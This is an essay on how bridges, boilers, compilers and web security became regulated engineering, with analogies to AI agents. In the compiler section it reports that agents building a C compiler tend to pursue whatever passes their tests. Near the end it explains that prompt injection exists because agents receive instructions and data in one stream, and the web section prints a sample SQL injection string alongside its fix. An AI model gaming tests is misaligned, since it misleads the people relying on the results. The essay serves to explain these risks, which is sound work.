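The footbridges clearly show how a neglected force can become important, but they are weak evidence for the forecast. Neither collapsed, and neither was the type of bridge that Petroski had thought most likely to fail. He also excludes the Minneapolis highway bridge that collapsed in 2007, because its connecting plates were too small and no new kind of behaviour was involved. Excluding it is consistent with the theory, but if footbridges that only swayed still count, almost any decade could appear to confirm the forecast.

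The generational explanation doesn't fit the dates very well either. Only 17 years passed between the completion of the Forth Bridge and the collapse of the Quebec Bridge, while Roebling's generation understood the danger of wind more than 80 years before the Tacoma Narrows collapse. Engineers do forget why a design works, but apparently not at regular intervals. Petroski expects the next test of the cycle around 2030. Whatever happens then, the warning about scale is useful, and it seems just as relevant to an AI agent that works well on short tasks and is then given much longer ones.

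### Boilers and the steamboat acts

Unlike bridge engineers, who usually had a theory and pushed it too far, boiler makers had hardly any theory to work from. James Watt kept his steam engines at low pressures of 5 to 15 pounds per square inch because he thought higher pressures were too dangerous. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers soon brought out high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and cheaper to run.

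In a paper on steam engines and software (reprinted in the IEEE *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021), Nancy Leveson argues that the use of steam engines grew faster than the knowledge needed to make them safe. Engineers soon understood how steam behaved in the cylinder, but not what happened in the boiler or how corrosion weakened it. They added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated. Explosions kept increasing, partly because operators had a financial reason to override these devices. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

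After a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people in 1830, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study boiler explosions. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. But the institute printed only 500 copies of its report, and few people who ran steamboats knew about it.

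In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and the House of Representatives finally agreed to legislate. The U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law that July. It required inspections but set no standard that boilers had to meet. A second act followed in August 1852, after seven explosions had killed more than 700 people in eight months, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*.

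| | 1838 act | 1852 act |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler inspections | Every six months | Before first use, then every year |
| Pressure test | None | One and a half times the working pressure |
| Pressure limit | None | 110 pounds per square inch for a standard new boiler |
| Who paid for inspections | The boat's owner | The government |
| Engineers | Owners had to hire skilled ones | Inspectors licensed them |
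| Lawsuits after an explosion | Courts presumed negligence | No such presumption |

In the 1852 test, inspectors filled the boiler with cold water and raised the pressure. A weak boiler would leak or split, but it would not explode, because water hardly expands when the pressure drops. The U.S. Congress set the standard boiler at 42 inches across, with iron plate a quarter of an inch thick, and inspectors had to rate other boilers by comparing their strength with it. The stress in a boiler's wall is roughly the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness. At the standard boiler's limit of 110 pounds per square inch, that is 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. A boiler 48 inches across, made of the same plate, reaches that stress at about 96 pounds of pressure, so it would need a lower limit. A passenger steamboat could not get its papers from the customs collector unless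 it complied.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) tested the 1838 and 1852 acts on data from the western rivers for 1825 to 1860. It found no effect from the 1838 act. After 1852, explosions per mile travelled were about 65% lower than its model would otherwise predict, even though Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained in 1853 that inspectors were too easy on owners. Disasters produced both laws, but only the second seems to have worked. An inspection law for AI agents could have the same weakness as the 1838 act if nobody knows what tests an agent should have to pass.

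Liability doesn't seem to have prevented many boiler explosions. The 1838 act presumed negligence, which made it easier for victims to sue, but few did, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. Explosions fell sharply after Congress removed that presumption and added a real boiler test.

Langlois and colleagues also show that steamboats were getting safer before 1852. Their figures imply 14 explosions in 1838 and 16 in 1850, while the total distance people travelled nearly tripled. One reason was the new "doctor" pump, which kept feeding water to the boiler when the boat stopped. The old pumps ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did, and the fire then overheated and weakened the exposed metal. This is why most explosions happened at or near docks. The researchers estimate that if the earlier trend had continued without the act, there would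 have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853, compared with an actual rate of 2.2. For 1860, the estimate is 3.7 and the actual rate 2.2, so the act may mostly have sped up improvements that were already under way.

They suggest that government research may have mattered more than regulation. This is hard to test because knowledge of the research spread only shortly before the stricter law. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the Franklin Institute study.

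### Insurers and the boiler code

The 1852 act didn't cover boilers in factories or locomotives, and it didn't prevent the worst steamboat disaster. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi with more than 2,000 people aboard, over five times its legal passenger limit, and probably more than 1,500 of them died. Workers had recently patched its boiler with thinner plate. *Learning from Ignorance* (Thomson, 2013) notes that the newspapers, full of the death of Lincoln's assassin the day before, gave the explosion little coverage.

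The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the following year. It inspected each boiler before insuring it and regularly afterwards, so it could see how careful its customers were. But insurance was optional, and Thomson reports that the rate of boiler accidents in the United States was still rising steeply after 1884. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain. Leveson says Britain had begun to enforce high standards in the late nineteenth century. The United States had about twice as many people, so population explains little of the difference, though the number of boilers may explain more.

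One explosion that year destroyed the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. An inspector had examined the boiler about three months earlier, and investigators blamed a hidden defect. A boiler at another shoe factory, in nearby Lynn, exploded in December 1906. Massachusetts then adopted the strictest boiler rules in the country, which a five-man board published in 1908.

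The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee in 1911 to write a general boiler code, and issued the first edition in 1914. It included very basic rules that defined the maximum allowable working pressure, set a minimum distance between rows of rivets and specified how much steam a relief valve had to be able to release. Most American states and Canadian provinces later wrote the code into law, which gave inspectors specific rules to enforce.

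By about 1970 boiler explosions in the United States had fallen almost to zero, although boilers ran at far higher pressures than in the nineteenth century. Thomson credits better steel, reliable welding, new ways of finding cracks, a better understanding of how metal breaks, and better operation and inspection. The code could put much of this into rules, but most of it wasn't yet available when the 1914 edition was written.

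## How compilers became routine engineering through theory and shared tests

A compiler turns source code into machine instructions by working out the structure of each statement, choosing instructions that do the same thing, and deciding where the machine should keep each value. Compiler writing matured without a disaster like the collapse of the Quebec Bridge or the explosion of the *Moselle*. In about 20 years it went from a risky project at IBM to a subject that universities taught to undergraduates.

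### FORTRAN I

IBM began its FORTRAN project in 1954 under John Backus, when most programmers still wrote machine instructions by hand. Programming and debugging accounted for up to three quarters of the cost of running a computer, according to Backus's *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*. Most existing tools for automating the work slowed the machine by a factor of five or ten, and programmers had concluded that nobody could automate efficient programming. The team feared that customers would reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones.

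In late 1954 the FORTRAN team expected to finish its compiler in about six months, and it kept expecting to need six more months until the compiler was ready in April 1957. Backus, Beeber and colleagues report in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* that the work took two and a half years and 18 man-years. They describe a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a job in four hours, using 47 statements. The compiler turned these into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The programmer thought that coding the job by hand might have taken three days. The team chose this example itself and admits that this makes it a poor measure, but customers also seem to have found FORTRAN useful. In April 1958 more than half of 26 surveyed installations used it for most of their problems.

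FORTRAN I was craft work of a very high standard. Backus says the team made up the language as it went along and didn't bother to study a similar proposal by Heinz Rutishauser carefully. Groups of one to three people each invented the techniques for their own part of the compiler. One part handled loops so efficiently that its output startled programmers who studied it, and no other compiler did as well until the middle or late 1960s. Padua (2000), in *The Fortran I Compiler*, calls FORTRAN I the first demonstration that a program could turn a high-level language into efficient machine code automatically.

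The FORTRAN compiler handled arithmetic in a more improvised way. In a + b * c, where * means multiplication, the convention is to multiply first. The FORTRAN team used a set of rules for every possible pair of operation and symbol to give each operation a level number, which determined the order of the work. A simplified version only needs brackets. It puts (( at the start of the formula and )) at the end, then replaces each + with ))+(( and each * with )*(. The formula becomes ((a))+((b)*(c)), which forces the multiplication to come first. This works, but it is hard to see why. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that, "believe it or not", the result has the right brackets.

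Other early compilers were less reliable. Knuth and Trabb Pardo (1976), in *The Early Development of Programming Languages*, quote J. H. Laning, who had helped write a compiler at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a few years before FORTRAN. Laning had no general idea of precedence (the rule that some operations come before others) and worried that somebody would write a reasonable formula that the compiler would get wrong. A compiler called IT, which hundreds of installations used, ignored precedence and worked from right to left, so 2 * 3 + 4 would come to 14 in IT and 10 in FORTRAN.

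### A grammar for formulas

Before 1960, groups writing compilers rarely published their methods and hardly ever used each other's, according to de Beer (2006), in *Translation*. This changed with Algol 60, a language that a committee of Europeans and Americans designed. Its official report defined which programs were legal in a notation that Backus had devised after FORTRAN. A cut-down grammar for formulas looks like this:

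```
<expression> ::= <term>   | <expression> + <term>
<term>       ::= <factor> | <term> * <factor>
<factor>     ::= a | b | c | ( <expression> )
```

The sign ::= means "consists of" and the vertical bar means "or". The real report has more rules and uses × for multiplication, but it handles precedence the same way.

The whole of a + b * c has to be an expression. The first rule splits it at the plus sign into the expression a and the term b * c, and the second rule splits b * c into the term b and the factor c. The wrong reading, (a + b) * c, is impossible because it would require a + b to be a term, and no rule lets a term contain a plus sign outside brackets. Two people working independently could write compilers from these three lines, and both compilers would group every formula the same way.

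The theory came soon afterwards. Early in 1960 Friedrich Bauer and Klaus Samelson published a clear general method for translating formulas, and many of the people writing Algol compilers built on it. Edsger Dijkstra and J. A. Zonneveld had an almost complete Algol 60 compiler in use that August, ten months after they started. In 1961 E. T. Irons separated the definition of a language from the program that translates it, so that one translator could in principle serve many languages. In 1962 Seymour Ginsburg and Gordon Rice showed that Algol's notation describes exactly the "context-free" languages that the linguist Noam Chomsky had defined in 1956. De Beer credits this result with turning the craft into a science.

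This history mostly fits Shaw's model, in which commercial production runs into problems and researchers respond with a theory. But part of the theory came from linguistics and was not a response to commercial problems. Researchers could apply it to programming partly because a committee had already defined a programming language precisely.

In 1965 Knuth published LR parsing, a general way to work out a program's structure from the grammar of its language. An LR parser reads symbols from left to right and keeps what it has read on a stack, a list that it changes only at one end. At each step it either adds the next symbol to the stack or replaces the last few items with the larger unit they form. It looks up which to do in a table calculated in advance from the grammar.

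Suppose the parser has read a + b and looks up the next symbol in its table. If the symbol is *, the parser adds it to what it has read, because b may be only the start of a longer term. If the symbol is +, the parser first combines a + b into a single expression. Parsing time grows only in proportion to the length of the program.

If a grammar allows two readings of the same text, filling in the table always produces a conflict, so the designer finds the ambiguity before anyone compiles a program. Some unambiguous grammars also produce conflicts, and the designer then has to rewrite them. Checking a grammar this way comes close to Shaw's hardest test of engineering, predicting how a product will behave by analysing its design.

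Knuth's tables were too big for most computers of the time, but in 1969 Frank DeRemer found a way to shrink them. In the early 1970s Stephen Johnson of Bell Labs wrote Yacc, a parser generator. The user supplies a grammar much like the one above, and Yacc calculates the table and produces the parser. Tools like this automated much of the work that had taken several man-years in the early 1960s, and students could write a small compiler as coursework. Making the compiled program run fast remained much harder.

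### The government starts testing compilers

Even with a good theory of grammar, manufacturers left out parts of a language or added their own. The United States adopted a standard for FORTRAN in 1966 and one for COBOL, a language for business programs, in 1968. Customers with computers from several manufacturers had good reason to want compilers that followed the standards, and the federal government had more computers than any other customer.

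The Air Force paid a contractor to build a conformance test for COBOL compilers between August 1967 and January 1969. The system, described in Electronic Systems Division's *User's Manual COBOL Compiler Validation System* (1970), held a library of small tests, each for one feature of the language. The user chose which parts of the standard to check, and the system assembled the relevant tests into COBOL programs. The compiler under test translated these programs, which then ran and compared their results with the correct ones. A test of addition might add 2 to 3 and check that the answer was 5. If a test failed, the user could quickly find the part of the standard it came from.

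The tests were based only on the standard, not on how existing compilers behaved. This was awkward at first because the compilers of the day were, according to the manual, "far from standard". The system therefore included a program to remove statements that a particular compiler couldn't handle.

The tests also deliberately left out how a compiler dealt with mistakes in a program, how efficient its output was, and whether the manufacturer's own additions worked. They covered only a sample of the possible combinations of features because there were far too many to test them all.

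Federal purchasing rules gave manufacturers a reason to care about the results. According to the *Validated Products List* (1991) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by October 1991 a compiler for a language with a federal standard had to be validated before a vendor could sell it to the government. A vendor that didn't comply could lose the bid or be in default on its contract. A COBOL compiler with known errors could still receive a certificate if the vendor corrected them within 12 months, and many did, including IBM's VS COBOL II. But compilers for Ada, the Defense Department's own language, had to pass every applicable test.

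Certificates lasted about a year. The General Services Administration's *Certificate of Validation* (1986) for a Cray supercomputer states that a COBOL compiler called CFT passed validation. CFT was Cray's Fortran compiler, so someone apparently used the COBOL form by mistake.

### Why the certificates ended

In April 1997 NIST announced that it was considering closing the validation service. After receiving comments, it allowed more time for others to take over. *Notice of Delayed Termination of Validation Services for Federal Information Processing Standards* (1997) set 30 September 1998 as the last possible date for the COBOL, FORTRAN and C services. According to the notice, NIST wanted to develop tests for emerging technologies instead of running a testing service. It offered its test materials to anyone who wanted to continue the service.

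*Compiler validation used to be a big thing*, a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, gives a different reason. NIST charged vendors for validation and needed enough of them to cover the service's costs. Too few remained after many computer manufacturers went out of business in the 1990s and Micro Focus came to dominate COBOL compilers.

The 1991 list gives some support for this, since the COBOL compilers that Amdahl and NCR offered were both versions of Micro Focus's product. But a shortage of COBOL vendors can't explain why NIST also closed its tests for the POSIX operating system standard and for a graphics format. The two reasons are compatible, since an agency is more likely to want a change of focus when the old work no longer pays for itself. The purchasing rules probably mattered too. In 1996 the government abolished the computer-buying regulation that the 1991 list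 cites, which must have given vendors less reason to pay for a certificate.

Shape of Code argues that having fewer vendors does more than testing to make compilers consistent. Programmers who all use the same two or three compilers rarely meet the differences that validation was supposed to remove. This is plausible, though compilers that agree with each other can still be wrong.

### What later testing found

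Compilers were often wrong. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah published the results of three years of testing C compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their output. Csmith avoids constructions that the C standard leaves open, so any difference in output meant that at least one compiler had a bug.

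"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Silent errors are worse because the source code is correct, so a programmer can read it for days without finding the cause.

Many of the bugs were in optimisation, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster. These bugs tended to appear only when a program combined features in an unusual way, and a validation suite mostly checks one feature at a time. Csmith showed that decades of heavy use and ordinary testing had left hundreds of errors in place. The government's tests had ended 13 years earlier, so the results don't establish how many faults a certified compiler had in 1991. According to Shape of Code, random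 testing is good at finding errors in the generated code, but checking every requirement in a language standard still takes a lot of expert work.

CompCert, a C compiler built by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France, did much better. It has a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that the code it produces behaves as the source program specifies. The Utah group found a few errors in parts that the proof did not cover, but no wrong-code errors in the part that it did, after about six years of processor time. The proof depends on the accuracy of its formal descriptions of C and of the machine, but this result is strong evidence that it prevented the kind of error found in the other compilers.

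### A C compiler written by agents

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes an experiment in which 16 AI agents wrote a C compiler. They produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The compiler can build version 6.9 of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. The work took two weeks, compared with the 18 man-years that IBM spent on FORTRAN I.

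The comparison overstates the agents' achievement, since IBM's team had to invent its methods. C has a detailed standard, and every compiler textbook covers parsing. The agents had no internet access, but their model had presumably been trained on those textbooks and on the published source code of other compilers. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the result and, according to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, thought it resembled a competent textbook implementation, the kind a strong team of undergraduates might write.

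The agents also had excellent tests, including the large collections of test programs that exist for C. The finished compiler passed 99% of GCC's "torture tests". *Parallel Claude Agents Build Linux-Compiling C Compiler*, a summary of the project, describes how they used GCC as a reference. Linux has thousands of files, so when it fails to start, it is hard to tell which one the new compiler got wrong. The agents therefore compiled a random selection of the files with their own compiler and the rest with GCC. If Linux failed, the fault was probably in a file their compiler had built. This narrowed the search and let several agents work on different bugs at once.

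According to the same summary, the tests have to be nearly perfect, because agents will pursue whatever passes them. The finished compiler illustrates this risk fairly well. It was good at producing correct programs, which the tests measured, but those programs ran more slowly with all its optimisations on than GCC's did with none. A single project can't show how much of the success came from the specification and tests rather than the model's ability, but the agents probably couldn't have worked unsupervised for so long without an automatic way to detect their mistakes.

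### Whether agents have anything like a C standard

A field can mature without a disaster, as compilers did. There were no famous deaths, hardly any lawsuits and no licences for compiler writers. The field had a product that people could specify precisely, and later a buyer large enough to insist on the specification. The specification seems to have mattered more, because the main theory was in place by 1965, before the Air Force had commissioned any tests. The buyer made manufacturers follow the same standard.

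Compilers also had an unusually easy path to maturity because the first person affected by a compiler bug is usually a programmer, who can run the program again and report the fault. In 1957, FORTRAN users reported bugs by telegram, and the team mailed correction cards to every installation. By contrast, when an AI agent refunds the wrong customer, the person harmed may not know that an agent was involved.

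Parts of an agent could mature the way compilers did. The format of a model's tool requests is easy to specify and test. So are some limits on what an agent may do. For example, ordinary code outside the model can enforce a rule that no refund exceeds the price of the order. Agents that write software can often use the software's existing specifications and tests.

The agent's main job is much harder to specify. No grammar gives an instruction to make refunds "where reasonable" a single meaning, and two models may interpret it differently without either being clearly wrong. The Air Force's contractor could work out the right answer to every test from the COBOL standard, but someone testing a refund agent has to decide the right answers first, and another organization would decide differently. Federal standards work on agents has begun, but if a large buyer demanded certificates today, they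 could cover little beyond the formats and limits.

Agents also lack the separation between instructions and data that compilers got with almost no extra work. A FORTRAN program reads its data as numbers, so nothing punched on a data card can become a new statement in the program. An agent receives its instructions and data as text in the same stream, with no table to identify which is which. Prompt injection depends on this lack of separation, and a better-written specification of the agent's task would not remove it.

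## How web security came to have enforceable rules

Web programmers faced the problem of instructions mixed with data long before AI agents existed. They had a good fix almost from the start, but many did not use it for years because nobody with power over them required it. Enforceable rules came later, from card networks, state legislatures, browser makers and most recently the European Union, and some worked much better than others.

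### SQL injection and its fix

Most websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop finds a customer's orders by pasting whatever email address the customer types into an SQL command. The first line below is the command for an ordinary customer. The second is the command when somebody types `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = 'ana@example.com'
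SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The attacker's first quotation mark closes the email address, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, every order matches, and the attacker gets every customer's orders. This attack is called SQL injection. Other inputs can alter or destroy the data.

The fix is a parameterized query, also called a prepared statement, which has a placeholder where the address should go:

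```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?
```

The database works out the structure of this command before it receives the address, so it can only treat the address as a value. The same attack now returns no records, because no customer has the email address `' OR '1'='1`. Placeholders can't stand for table or column names, so a few commands need other precautions, but for ordinary values the fix is complete and takes almost no effort. AI models have no equivalent placeholder to stop prompt injection.

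### How slowly the fix spread

Java programmers could use prepared statements by 1997, a year before a hacker magazine published probably the first public description of SQL injection. In January 2003 the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a group of volunteers, issued a list of the ten most critical flaws in web applications. In the press release, *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities*, Williams (2003) complained that organisations spent heavily on securing their networks but neglected their applications. By the following year, OWASP was recommending prepared statements in *A6 2004 Injection Flaws* (2004).

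OWASP has revised the list several times. Its own pages, together with SecurityWeek, MITRE (a US non-profit that catalogues software flaws), SC Magazine's *OWASP Top 10 released for 2013* (2013) and Semgrep's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, give injection these places:

| Edition | Rank of injection |
|---|---|
| 2003 | 6 |
| 2004 | 6 |
| 2007 | 2 |
| 2010 | 1 |
| 2013 | 1 |
| 2017 | 1 |
| 2021 | 3 |
| 2025 | 5 |

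These ranks are a poor measure of how common SQL injection was. In 2010 OWASP began to rank flaws by risk and not just by how often they occurred. Since 2021 the category has also included cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to pass malicious code to its visitors. The category fell from third to fifth in 2025 only because misconfiguration and software supply chain failures moved above it.

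MITRE's *2011 CWE/SANS Top 25* (2011) ranked SQL injection first among all software weaknesses, 13 years after it was first publicly described. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) describes it as low in frequency but still high in impact. The fix for SQL injection therefore seems to have become normal practice during the 2010s.

Better tools probably did more than the lists to bring this about. Popular web frameworks played the same role for database queries that the steel company's tables had played for beams. They started writing the queries for programmers and using parameters by default, so a programmer had to bypass that default to create the flaw. OWASP similarly links recent progress on login flaws to wider use of standard frameworks.

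### The card networks' contracts

OWASP's list was voluntary, but it gained some force from the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which Visa, Mastercard and other card networks introduced in December 2004. OWASP (2010) names PCI DSS among the standards that refer to the list. The networks could enforce the standard without a law because their contracts require banks to make merchants comply, and the banks' contracts pass that requirement and any fines on to the merchants. The largest merchants need an assessment every year, while most small ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire.

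The case for PCI DSS is that it reached a huge number of businesses that no regulator was checking, and that some of its rules are concrete and sensible. For example, a shop may not keep a card's three-digit security code after the payment goes through, so a thief who copies the shop's database won't get the code. In 2009 a Visa executive also said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach.

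Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for merchants, illustrates the case against. It passed its assessment in April 2008. In January 2009 it disclosed a huge theft of card data, and prosecutors later found that intruders had first broken into its corporate network, by SQL injection, in December 2007, four months before it passed. Visa then took Heartland off its list of compliant companies. If every breach leads to a finding that the victim wasn't compliant after all, Visa's claim can never be wrong, and it doesn't help a merchant judge whether passing means anything.

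One PCI rule also let merchants install a web application firewall instead of having their applications reviewed, which could leave flaws in the applications. PCI DSS probably improved how shops stored card data, but as a way to get programmers to write secure applications, it seems to have produced mostly paperwork.

### California makes breaches public

In April 2002 an intruder got into a California state data centre that held payroll records for about 265,000 state employees, who did not hear about it until late May. That year California passed a law requiring organisations to tell residents when an unauthorised person had probably obtained their personal data. The law took effect on 1 July 2003 and covered names combined with a Social Security number, a driving licence number, or a bank or card number with its access code.

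The law made security failures embarrassing and expensive but set no security standard, leaving organisations to work out how to avoid those failures. It exempted encrypted data, which gave them a good reason to encrypt.

In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. After an outcry it also notified more than 100,000 people in other states, where the law mostly didn't require it to. Other states then copied California's law, and by 2018 all 50 had a similar one. These laws made breaches visible, and economists later linked them to a modest fall in identity theft. But customers learn from a notice only that something went wrong, and an organisation can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

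### What a certificate authority does

The strictest rules apply to certificate authorities. Encryption is of little use if the website at the other end is an impostor, so a site's owner obtains a certificate from an authority, which first checks that the owner controls the site's domain name. The certificate is a file, signed by the authority, that ties the domain name to the site's public key. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities. When somebody visits a bank's website, the browser checks that a trusted authority signed the certificate, that the certificate names the right domain, and that the server holds the matching private key.

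Any authority on the list could issue a certificate for any website. A small Dutch company could issue one for Google, and browsers all over the world would accept it. The Register's *Security mandates aim to shore up shattered SSL system* reported in 2011 that about 650 organisations could issue certificates that browsers would accept.

### The DigiNotar breach

That company was DigiNotar. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security firm that investigated the breach, traces the attack. An intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached its certificate-issuing servers on 1 July and made the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar had a daily check that compared issued certificates with its records, but the check wasn't working until 19 July.

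DigiNotar then hired a security firm and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed one for Google. It did not promptly tell its customers or the government. *Operation Black Tulip*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, lists this among the main failings. Investigators eventually counted 531 false certificates, and there may have been more, because the intruder had tampered with the logs.

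In August somebody used that certificate to impersonate Google to users at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The attackers probably fed false entries to the servers that translate website names into addresses, so that people trying to visit Google reached an impostor site that could collect their passwords and email. Google's Chrome browser detected the impersonation because Google had built in a list of the proper certificates for its own sites. On 28 August an Iranian user posted Chrome's warning on a Google help forum.

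The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most of the browser makers that still trusted the company did the same. A court declared it bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post.

This punishment also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Many Dutch public services relied on DigiNotar's certificates. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* says that revoking them stopped people in the Netherlands from buying and selling cars and clearing customs electronically. According to SCL's *The DigiNotar Case*, the government arranged for Microsoft to delay the update that would block the certificates, even though some might have been false.

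Comodo, another authority, had suffered a similar breach in March 2011 but disclosed it and stayed in business. Markham (2011), in *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*, argued that this made covering up a breach a huge gamble. Comodo was also much larger, so removing it would have broken far more websites.

### What the audits had missed

DigiNotar had passed its audits. On 1 November 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) issued it a three-year certificate of compliance, subject to yearly checks. Ten months later, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) reported outdated software on the public web servers and no antivirus protection on the servers investigated. DigiNotar kept its certificate servers in a very secure room, but an intruder could reach them over the network, and a single weak password gave access to all of them.

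Schultze (2011) asked whether Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, would keep accepting PricewaterhouseCoopers' audits, in a Mozilla mailing list thread titled *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*. A contributor who had worked as an auditor replied that audits assess degrees of risk, but browser makers treated them as pass or fail, and that nobody clearly understood what an audit was supposed to prove. Another thought many auditors did just enough work to look thorough. He suggested refusing an auditor's work for six months after a client's first breach, a year after the second and permanently after the third. This would give auditors a reason to look harder, but it would also punish careful auditors whose clients were unlucky.

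### Rules that were already in draft

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and browser makers, adopted its Baseline Requirements on 22 November 2011. They cover how authorities check identities, protect their systems and revoke certificates. The requirements were not a response to the DigiNotar breach, although it had become public less than three months earlier.

The DigiNotar breach may have added some urgency to the CA/Browser Forum's baseline rules, but there is little sign that it sped them up. Markham (2010), in *CABForum Minimum Requirements*, offered people a look at the sixteenth draft in September 2010. In April 2011, two months before the intruder reached DigiNotar, Davidson (2011), in *CA/Browser Forum releases draft SSL Baseline Requirements for public input*, announced a public draft that members had been working on for two years. The announcement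 expressed hope that auditors could start using the rules in June 2011, but they took effect on 1 July 2012.

The DigiNotar breach did lead to a separate set of network security rules. The CA Security Council's *Standards and Industry Regulations Applicable to Certification Authorities* (2013) attributes them to that breach and others and dates them to 1 January 2013, a lag of 16 months.

Version 1.1 of the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements* (2012) states that its rules are not mandatory until the makers of browsers and similar software adopt and enforce them. When The Register asked five browser makers in December 2011, only Opera had committed to doing so.

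In *Updating Mozilla's CA Certificate Policy in regards to CABForum BRs*, Wilson (2012) proposed that Mozilla require compliance too. A representative of the Dutch government's certificate programme wanted to wait until auditors could test for it. Gervase Markham of Mozilla replied that outsiders could already see whether authorities were following some of the rules, and that Mozilla could enforce those rules immediately. Others complained that the forum worked in private and hadn't required independent audits of the outside firms that did some of the authorities' work.

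Mozilla (2013) made the rules compulsory in February 2013 and said that it could remove authorities that issued improper certificates. Entrust's *Mozilla Endorses SSL Baseline Requirements* (2013) reported that most major authorities had already been complying for eight months. Entrust was an authority, so it had an interest in saying so, but the authorities had plausibly seen the requirement coming and may even have welcomed it. The security blog ritter.vg had reported, citing three sources, that authorities would accept costlier checks only if their competitors had to do the same.

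### Certificate Transparency

Google had no way to learn that DigiNotar had issued a certificate in its name, and written rules couldn't fix that. In November 2011 Google researchers proposed that certificate authorities publish every certificate, but some objected that this would reveal proprietary information.

The resulting system, Certificate Transparency, uses public logs that anyone can read. Operators can add to these logs but can't secretly alter them. The system relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from data. Finding different data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

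Suppose a log contains four certificates, A, B, C and D. The log calculates a fingerprint, called a hash, of each one. It then combines the hashes of A and B into a new hash, does the same for C and D, and combines those two new hashes into a single hash called the root. Changing any certificate would change the root.

To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies only the fingerprint of D and the combined fingerprint of A and B. Anyone can combine these with the fingerprint of C and check whether the result matches the root. Doubling the size of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million certificates needs about 20. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

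Updating a log could take hours, and certificate authorities refused to wait that long before issuing a certificate. So the log immediately returns a signed promise to add the certificate soon. The authority normally puts promises from several logs into the certificate, and the browser rejects a certificate with too few.

A false certificate can still work for a while, but only if the attacker publishes it or also controls the logs. The intruder made the Google certificate on 10 July 2011, and its heavy use began on 4 August. If authorities had been logging certificates then, Google would have had more than three weeks to spot it, provided someone was watching the logs.

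*Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, by Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, describes how Chrome introduced the logging requirement in stages to avoid breaking websites. From early 2015 it applied only to premium certificates, which lost their special display in the browser if they hadn't been logged. Chrome then imposed it on certain authorities that had issued improper certificates. In July 2018 Chrome began requiring logging for every certificate issued after 30 April that year, and Apple did the same for those issued after 15 October. Firefox followed in 2025. It took almost seven years after the DigiNotar breach for any big browser to require logging for all new certificates.

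Stark and colleagues found that errors were rare, partly because a few authorities could do nearly all the work and website owners had to do nothing. *Our Story*, Certificate Transparency's own history, credits the logs with revealing that Symantec, a large US authority, had improperly issued thousands of certificates. The major browsers and operating systems all stopped trusting Symantec. In 2024, after years of compliance failures by Entrust, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from that authority.

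### Software makers and the Cyber Resilience Act

The companies that wrote insecure software mostly escaped liability. Their licences limited what customers could claim, and courts usually upheld these terms. When a bug in its bidding software led the American construction company M.A. Mortenson to bid $1.95 million too low, the Washington Supreme Court held in 2000 that it could recover no more than the price of the software. Customers without a contract generally couldn't recover purely financial losses under negligence law. The EU's new strict liability for defective software won't change that, since it covers only injury, damaged property and lost personal data.

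The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates software and connected devices directly. It became law in December 2024, but its main requirements apply only from 11 December 2027. Makers will then be barred from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities and will have to provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Most makers will be able to assess their own products, but some higher-risk products will need an outside check. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

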